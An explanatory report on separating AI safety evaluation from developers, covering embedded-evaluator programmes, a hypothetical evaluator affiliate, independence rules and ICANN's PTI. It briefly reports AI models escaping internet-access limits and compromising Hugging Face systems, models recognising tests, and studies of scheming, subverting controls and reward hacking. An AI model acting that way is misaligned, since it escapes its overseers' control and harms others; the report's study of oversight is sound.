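# Separating AI safety evaluation from AI developers, and letting customers replace the evaluator

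## What is AI safety evaluation, and why separate it from the developer?

AI safety evaluation is the testing and review of an AI model, its safeguards and its developer's practices, to judge whether the model could cause serious harm. Evaluators typically ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether it could break into computer systems, and whether it behaves as its makers intend when nobody is checking. Developers, the companies that train and release advanced models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), do most of this work themselves. When they bring in an outside evaluator, they usually decide what it may examine, and sometimes they also pay it.

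One proposed remedy is for the developer to move its evaluation team into an affiliate, a separate legal entity controlled by the developer or by whoever controls the developer. Customers who rely on the results would then have the right to replace the evaluator or take over its work. The closest working model is Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN. PTI keeps the central registries of the internet's addressing system, and its customers have a formal way to replace it. Whether this arrangement would suit AI depends on what an evaluator does and how much of the work the developer controls.

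### One evaluation, from access to release

SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in September 2026.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) through an API, the kind of programming interface that paying users also have. Some evaluators, including SecureBio, have also received versions without the usual refusals, so they can measure what a model knows rather than what its safeguards let through. The evaluator and developer also agree on a testing period. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days for Astra.

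The evaluator then tests the model, typically by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses. In biology, much depends on choosing questions that represent the real obstacle to building a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the example of a "bottleneck assessment", in which experts identify the abilities a person would need to develop a biological weapon. The test, perhaps a set of questions on laboratory protocols, has to measure those abilities. A quiz on pathogens may measure only the model's general knowledge of microbiology. Evaluators also attack the model's safeguards, using the tricks a malicious user would try.

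Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a model could substantially assist with severe harm. Someone has to judge from the scores whether the model has crossed a threshold. If they decide it has, the developer adds safeguards, and someone then assesses whether those work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer publishes a "system card" with the new model, which often mentions evaluation results but can give little detail on how the testers reached them. Some evaluators also publish their own account. SecureBio's account included a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted. SecureBio disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment and was given four business days in the end. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation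 often needs 20 or more.

The developer decides whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to KPBS as a cycle of tests and fixes that informs this decision. If the developer dislikes the results, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, disclose the problem, or postpone the release. An evaluator like SecureBio can advise the developer and publish its findings, but it cannot block or delay the release.

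### Where the developer's interest can enter

A developer earns money from a model once customers can use it, and each week of testing gives rivals another week to release first. The same company controls most of the steps above. Developers largely dictate what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

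The choice of tests matters because an evaluator can only find what it is allowed to look for. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. When it agreed to a pilot at OpenAI in November 2026, OpenAI limited its access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A narrow scope lets a small team work in depth, but it also leaves the developer with a say over which dangers are not examined.

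The same is true of time, and SecureBio's four days were not an isolated case of short notice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation nonprofit, told KPBS that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the rush to the companies having all the bargaining power.

Outside evaluators' access varies widely from one engagement to the next. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit and probably the best-known outside evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk reports. For one review, METR records that Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For a later one, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had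 cut from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had less access at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when it investigated an incident with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Interpretation is the least visible of these openings, and weak science makes it wider. Alex Mallen of Redwood told KPBS that it is very difficult to learn much from results about behaviour outside the test settings. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Two competent teams can therefore interpret the same scores differently. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists reasoning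 flaws that reviewers should watch for, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or using supportive data while dismissing the rest. Any team can make these mistakes, but one whose employer has a launch date has a reason to make them in favour of launching, and may do so without noticing.

The last issue is publication. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is real, but it is hard to separate from the wish to avoid embarrassment, because the facts a company considers intellectual property may be the same facts that are relevant to a model's risks.

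Most of this evidence shows that developers can influence an evaluation at every stage. It also shows that they do influence how much time is allowed for it. It does not show that a developer has knowingly passed a dangerous model, but such a case might not become known, since a missed hazard can stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

### Degrees of separation, and rights over the evaluator

Companies and regulators in other industries have met similar conflicts by pulling the two activities apart, a remedy with the general name of structural separation. It comes in three degrees:

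- **Functional separation** keeps the activity inside one company, in a division with its own managers, staff rules and information barriers.
- **Legal separation** places it in an affiliate with its own board and accounts, though the parent may still own and control the affiliate.
- **Ownership separation** places it in an organisation that the parent neither owns nor controls.

Apart from separation, two rights affect who can remove the evaluator. A replacement right lets its holder end an evaluator's appointment and have the work moved to another evaluator. A step-in right lets its holder temporarily take over a failing provider's work, directly or through a substitute, without ending the contract. Any customer could hold either right. A customer here is anyone who relies on the evaluator's results, such as a business that builds on the model, a cloud provider, an insurer or a public buyer.

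No developer owns SecureBio or METR, so they are already at the most separate end of the scale. Yet SecureBio got only four days with Astra, and METR could not query the model whose behaviour it was investigating. Separate ownership protects an evaluator's judgement from the developer's managers, but it gives the evaluator no right to use the developer's systems or influence its schedule. An affiliate would be less independent but would presumably have easier access.

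### Who evaluates now

Developers' internal teams do most of the safety evaluation. Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, these teams assess both capabilities and safeguards. Outsiders may confirm their work, repeat it by other methods or provide expertise that the company lacks.

Few organisations outside the developers evaluate AI safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation on AI verification, estimates that there are a few dozen worldwide. METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Redwood Research and the research nonprofit Transluce do much of the published work. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test frontier models, largely by arrangement with the developers. Lawmakers in several US states have begun to provide for independent verification organisations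 (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

How these groups are funded affects how far anyone can trust them, and METR has the most explicit rules. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* adds that it cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The rule on employees used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder once described the group as open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided that senior decision-makers were not involved and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Its backers now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.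 In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, so an evaluator can evidently raise substantial funding without relying on developers.

METR still has ties to AI companies. It uses large amounts of free model access and works on unreleased models, and it has disclosed that together these give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. KPBS also reports disclosures that METR works out of a shared research centre that hosts staff from AI labs, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have attacked METR's independence, citing ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, regards some of this as unavoidable. He told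 KPBS that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

In July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed the limits on their internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone testing a finished model through an API could hardly have caught this, because the weakness lay in how OpenAI ran and contained its models internally. The incident strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, who come from outside the developer but work inside it with access comparable to an employee's.

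On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on all frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). He committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day.

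Anthropic's first agreement followed on 18 September, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it as investment "in AI safety", which could include much else.

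Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. It presents this arrangement as an interim step and has said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The agreement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can take on other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported.

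Besides the fee, the two firms already had a commercial partnership. Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on its model, Claude, and that Accenture would build a dedicated practice around it. An adverse finding by Faculty could therefore hurt a product that other Accenture teams help clients adopt. KPBS found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators without such ties.

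At the end of September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic then went beyond the accord, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

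Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations take part, each with a set subject. The table draws on OpenAI's description and on accounts by two of the evaluators, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

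| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Form of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline |
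| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers on site, with OpenAI's own staff as the main audience |

Outside researchers soon compared this with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can propose others. It may not publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently,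 according to terms quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

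The reports from these pilots are not out yet, so the first results of embedded work come from two earlier, smaller engagements that Charnock and colleagues describe. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unnoticed vulnerabilities. The other engagement was the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, which involved so much material that METR and Redwood had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

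### Inside or outside?

The main argument for leaving evaluation to the developer is that staff who have followed a model through training know which results look odd and whom to ask about them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore holds that outside assessment can complement internal work but not replace it. The Forum represents the companies being evaluated, so its view should be treated with caution, but few evaluators would dispute that staff have this knowledge. That is why evaluators want to work inside the company. METR's three weeks at Anthropic suggest how far access can make up for unfamiliarity, since one outsider with an insider's view of a single system found what the insiders had missed. One trial of that size is too little to show how often this would happen.

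The internal team is also faster, because it can test each checkpoint as it appears and start again the same afternoon. An outside assessment needs contracts, clearances and staff time on both sides, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may slow or displace other work. Standard contracts and evaluators based permanently on site would remove some of that delay. Developers also impose the deadlines that evaluators complain of, and a developer that gives an evaluator four days cannot fairly object that outsiders have no time to learn the system.

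Security is the harder objection, because every additional organisation with access to an unreleased model is another place from which the model or the secrets behind it could leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Evaluators are still targets, however. Attackers stole a key for access to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the developer's site can reduce this risk, since the material can stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can vet and supervise visitors and limit what they carry out. But people who work on site also see more, including things they did not come to look at.

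Another argument is that safety is the developer's responsibility. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered Amodei's essay by saying that a company unsure of a product's safety should not release it. A developer that could point to somebody else's certificate might feel less responsible. Anthropic has tried to pre-empt this concern by stating that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability. Separation would change whose judgement the rest of the world has to rely on, but nobody is proposing that developers stop testing their own models.

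The case for moving evaluation outside the developer is strongest here. Anthropic concedes that a developer cannot publish everything that bears on its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore receive a conclusion without the evidence they need to check it. They have to rely on their trust in whoever reached it, and a company that profits from the release will have difficulty earning that trust even when it is right.

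Embedded evaluation places an outside organization's staff inside the developer, to combine the benefits of internal and external evaluation. It partly achieves this on access and security. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who carries out the reviews, and in Accenture's case the company under review also pays for the work. The businesses, insurers and public bodies that will depend on the findings had no part in choosing these evaluators. A replacement right would give them a say in whether an evaluator keeps the job.

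## Would an affiliate of the developer count as a separate evaluator?

Most rules that lawmakers and researchers have written for AI evaluators call for independence from the developer. An affiliate would remain under the developer's control, so it would probably fail nearly all of them. It could still be better than an internal team, depending on how much control the developer gave up when setting it up.

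No developer, evaluator or lawmaker appears to have published a detailed plan for such an affiliate. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic partnered with Accenture to "spin out" an evaluation practice, but that practice is part of Accenture, not an affiliate of Anthropic. The design below is therefore hypothetical. It gives the affiliate about as much independence as a controlled company could have, so that the remaining weaknesses come from the control itself.

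### A design to test

Suppose a developer moves its evaluation team into a new company and keeps all the shares. The arrangement might look like this:

- Charter: the affiliate exists to find and report serious hazards in the parent's models, and the parent cannot change this purpose alone.
- Board: the parent picks two of five directors. A panel of customers, such as insurers, business users and public bodies, picks the other three for fixed terms.
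- Budget: the parent commits several years of funding in advance, under a formula linked to what it spends on training models.
- Staff: employees work only for the affiliate, hold no shares in the parent and wait a year before taking a job there.
- Model access: the affiliate can use the same systems and documents, and talk to the same people, as the parent's own risk assessors. The parent must explain any refusal in writing.
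- Publication: the affiliate writes and publishes its own reports. The parent has a fixed number of days to ask for redactions, on listed grounds.
- Release: the affiliate gives an opinion before each model comes out. The parent can override an adverse opinion only by a vote of its own board, and must then publish the opinion and its reasons.

The access terms follow Charnock and colleagues' recommendations for embedded evaluators. They also want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the developer's board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and eventually to a government body if nobody else deals with them. The board vote in this design goes a little further by making named directors responsible for a release that the evaluator advised against.

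A veto would be stronger still, but it would make the affiliate part of the parent's management, since deciding when to sell a product is a management decision. It would also make an adverse opinion more damaging to the parent, which would then be more tempted to influence the affiliate in less visible ways.

### How the parent could keep control

A company's owners normally choose its directors. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders. By default, then, the directors of an evaluator wholly owned by an AI developer would owe their loyalty to the company they were judging. To change that, the evaluator's charter would have to state a different purpose, reserve most board seats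 for outsiders and let the parent remove them only for misconduct. It would also have to stop the parent from changing these terms without the outsiders' consent.

Even then, the parent would probably choose the first chief executive, since the team would come from its own staff. Outside directors who meet a few times a year would get most of their information from that person. The promises in the charter would mean little unless somebody other than the parent could sue to enforce them.

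The parent can also influence an affiliate through funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" An independent firm that loses one developer may have others, but an affiliate's only client is also its owner. Unlike METR, an affiliate could not refuse developers' money. Multi-year funding, held by a trustee who pays it out whatever the findings, would protect the affiliate until the term ended, but the parent would still decide whether to renew it. The parent would also supply things a budget does not fully cover, such as computing power and its engineers' time, and could be slow to provide them.

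Staff who came from the developer might still hold its shares or options. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says the AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock-market listings, so a long-serving employee's shares could be worth far more than her salary. An opinion that delayed a major release might reduce the shares' value. The charter could require staff to sell their holdings to the parent before they start, at a price fixed in advance, and could bar bonuses linked to the parent's results. The parent's influence over careers would be harder to remove. It would be the obvious next employer for anyone who had spent years studying its models, and a one-year wait would delay that move without making it unattractive. A longer wait would deter good applicants, in a field that has few of them.

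Control over access probably gives the parent the most power over the affiliate, because the parent runs the systems that the affiliate needs to examine. A duty to explain refusals helps only when the affiliate knows what to ask for, and it may not know that a document exists. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, timed by the evaluator, among the options for embedded work. A right to make them would leave the parent less time to prepare, and standing access to logs would also help. Even then, the affiliate could miss records it doesn't know about, and the parent can change its systems faster than anyone can amend an access agreement.

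The parent might also seek approval over what the affiliate publishes. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still trying on 5 October to control what evaluators publish. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved a right to approve reports by newer firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over full reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing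 confidential information without the company's consent.

A good clause would limit redactions to a short list of grounds and set a deadline. Charnock and colleagues would also have the evaluator state whether a redaction is material to its conclusions, so readers know when something important is missing. The parent would still be the first to decide what counts as a trade secret. It could also influence a report without making a formal request, if the affiliate's managers learned which findings led to long arguments and began leaving them out of the draft.

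Finally, the parent could close or reorganise the affiliate. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given areas such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI disputes this. According to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders of this research all report to its head of safety. Whichever description is fairer, a company can reorganise an internal team without anyone else's consent. An affiliate's charter could require its outside directors' consent and a long notice period before the parent closes or merges it.

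The parent could also keep the affiliate open while its managers gradually came to rely on a new internal team instead. The duty to publish the affiliate's opinion before each release limits this, because outsiders would at least see when the parent had gone against that opinion.

If the parent accepted all of these clauses, its shares would carry few of the usual powers, and the arrangement would be close to ownership separation. If it accepted only some, it would probably keep the powers most useful to it. An outsider should therefore read the charter before concluding anything from the evaluator's status as a separate company.

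### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to a developer's staff, so the staff need to know what they are allowed to say. A dispute at OpenAI showed how important this can be. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three researchers, whom the press named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on teams focused on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

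OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. AFP reported that the conduct included work involving an outside evaluation organisation. In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders said that a thorough investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said that a public exchange about individual cases would not be productive. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired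 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

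Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers also published a joint letter, in which they wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

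Wang said that OpenAI had fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. The joint letter adds that she notified an executive after accidentally clicking on a sensitive message, and that the group coordinated its outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

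Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, or OpenAI may have used a rule as a pretext, and the answer may differ among the three. Either way, OpenAI set the limits on contact with evaluators, investigated the alleged breaches and decided the penalty.

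The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* and calls it highly relevant to repairing the damage. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but METR is one of the four evaluators in the programme that OpenAI announced in November. Apollo's terms in the same programme are explicit but restrictive, since they allow substantive conversations only with approved staff.

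An affiliate could be safer for the developer's staff to contact than an outside evaluator. Confidentiality agreements often allow people to share information within a corporate group, so a researcher who passed a document to the affiliate might not be sending it outside the group. The parent could also promise not to discipline anyone for giving the affiliate information in good faith, and let an outside arbitrator settle disputed cases. But it would still control the researcher's pay, projects and promotion, and could dismiss her on other grounds.

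Clear rules may not be enough to get employees to talk. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees with these fears might confide even less in an evaluator that their employer owns.

### Would existing rules accept an affiliate?

A good charter would not be enough to make outsiders trust a developer's affiliate, because researchers and governments have begun to set their own conditions for who may evaluate. The table applies several of these conditions and the US rule for auditors of company accounts. Its entries on state and federal AI laws rely on summaries by Kalkar and colleagues.

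| Rule | Status | Relevant condition | Would an affiliate pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' letter of 18 September 2026 | Voluntary | No ownership or governance by a frontier AI company | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audit by a third party | Probably not |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Expertise, independence and documented methods, for designation as an IVO | Probably not |
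| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Independence from the AI industry, for a voluntary licence | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Assessment every six months by a federally licensed IVO | Probably not, though the licensing terms would decide |
| SEC auditor independence rule | In force for financial audits | No investment by the client in the auditor | No |

The researchers' letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is the clearest of these. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research and evaluation organisations. The signatories, who include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, ask frontier AI companies not to own or govern the evaluators they host, do other significant business with them, or make payments to them that depend on the findings.

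An affiliate could meet most of the letter's other conditions, such as being open about its methods, communicating directly with the developer's board and having the same access as senior staff. It could also be one of the several evaluators that the signatories want each developer to host. But it would still fail the condition on ownership. A developer might try to get round this by placing the evaluator under a foundation that also controlled the developer, so that the AI company did not own the evaluator. That might satisfy the wording about ownership, but the same people would control both organisations. Some signatories run evaluation groups that would compete with an affiliate for work, so they stand to gain from the condition as well as having a reason for it.

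Charnock and colleagues quote an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit ...". A company that the developer controls is hardly a third party in the ordinary sense, and its audit would be hard to call independent. However, the audit covers compliance with the law and does not replace the testing of each model. A developer could have its affiliate test models throughout the year and still hire an outside auditor for the annual audit, who might check how well the affiliate had done its work.

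California leaves developers more freedom. Under SB 813, organisations can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO), but developers don't have to use one. An affiliate could therefore keep evaluating without the designation. If it applied, the agency would have to decide whether a company can show independence from its parent. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest developers that might use an affiliate, both backed the bills. Anthropic supported them in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them, according to CNBC.

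Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues still list it as a proposed law. If Congress passed it, large developers would need an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which helped to draft the bill, told CNBC that without government involvement, evaluators could come to depend on large AI labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. A wholly owned evaluator would depend on its lab from the start, so it seems unlikely to get a licence under a law written with that worry in mind.

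The strictest comparison comes from accounting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sets out when an auditor is independent in Rule 2-01 of its Regulation S-X. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the accountant capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rule also says that an accounting firm is not independent of a client if the client, or a company the client controls, has a direct investment in the firm. By this standard, an evaluator owned by the developer would not be independent, however good its work was.

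Under the same rule, the SEC considers, among other things, whether an auditor ends up acting as the client's management. An evaluator with a veto over releases arguably would be acting as the developer's management. The rule does not apply to AI evaluation, and safety may justify giving evaluators powers that auditors do not need. But a reviewer who helped decide to release a model is no longer well placed to judge whether that decision was sound.

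All six rules concern whose claims outsiders should accept. None would prevent a developer from moving its own team into an affiliate and also hiring an independent evaluator.

### The case for an affiliate

The best argument for an affiliate is that a developer might show an affiliate more than it would show an outsider. Besides the security advantages of working on site, Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators can follow up unexpected findings more easily and respond faster after an incident, because they already have access. An affiliate could have these advantages permanently. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly, which is easier for a permanent organisation than for a team that has to negotiate each visit.

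An affiliate that served only its parent would also address developers' worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such an affiliate would need neither measure. But its staff would never see how another developer handles the same risk, so they might mistake their parent's habits for normal practice.

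How much an affiliate's extra access helps depends on the developer. Anthropic already gives the METR team roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, so an affiliate there might see little that METR cannot. At a developer that gives outsiders less access, an affiliate could in principle see far more. But a developer that is reluctant to show outsiders its systems may also be reluctant to let an affiliate publish its findings. In that case, the extra access would help the parent manage its risks but give the public little more information.

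Outside evaluators also have too few people. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". The developers already employ many of the people who know how to do this work. Moving them into an affiliate would put them in an organisation with its own accounts and a public record, where outsiders could start to judge their work, though it would not increase the number of experts.

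Outside evaluators have ties of their own. In November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September letter, for its closeness to industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he points out that the head of Guidelight, one of the groups he examines, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and that a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. Such links do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they do mean that evaluators under separate ownership can still have the same backgrounds and funders, and perhaps the same blind spots. A former job at OpenAI is still a much weaker tie than a current owner who controls the budget, so these ties make outsiders less independent, but not as dependent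 as an affiliate.

An affiliate might also be a first step towards separate ownership. An internal team is difficult to hand over because its contracts, records and computer systems are mixed up with the rest of the company's. An affiliate would have its own, along with managers used to running a separate organisation. A new owner, perhaps a nonprofit with pooled funding, could take it over without interrupting the work, provided that the agreement on access to the parent's models stayed in force after the transfer. Without that access, the team could not evaluate the models.

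An affiliate created as a first step toward separate evaluation could become permanent. When lawmakers proposed mandatory outside review, the developer could cite a respectable affiliate as a reason not to require it. Kalkar and colleagues already worry that evaluation on the companies' terms is becoming normal, and a wholly owned evaluator could strengthen that tendency. To prevent this, the affiliate's founding documents could set a date by which the parent must give up ownership, or name events that would bring the date forward, such as interference with a report. The parent would have little reason to enforce such a clause against itself, so someone else, such as the customers who rely on the affiliate's reports, would need the right to enforce it.

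## How does ICANN's affiliate work, and can its customers replace it?

PTI's customers can take its work away, but this is far easier for some than for others. The registries that hand out network addresses and the engineers who write internet standards can leave by giving notice. The operators of domains such as .com and .uk would have to win a long series of votes. None of these groups appears to have started the process in the ten years since PTI began work.

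### What ICANN and PTI do

The internet depends on a few shared lists. To find a website whose address ends in .uk, a computer may first need the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .uk, and the servers that answer queries about it. Networks also need addresses that nobody else is using, and software needs agreed codes for the options in internet standards. The lists of these names, numbers and codes (called "protocol parameters") are the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) registries. ICANN, a nonprofit based in California, is responsible for them, and the staff of its affiliate, PTI, keep them up to date.

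Most of this is careful clerical work. Other bodies make the policies, and PTI checks that a request follows them before changing a list. PTI staff may not publicly promote their own policies about domain names.

From 1998 to 2016 ICANN did the work under contract to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. NTIA could inspect the work, put it out to competition and make ICANN help a successor, according to BTW Media's *NTIA's IANA contract as a source of discipline*. NTIA also checked each change to the root zone before it took effect. It used its power over the contract in March 2012, when it cancelled a tender because no bid met its requirements. ICANN won the contract that July only after a second round.

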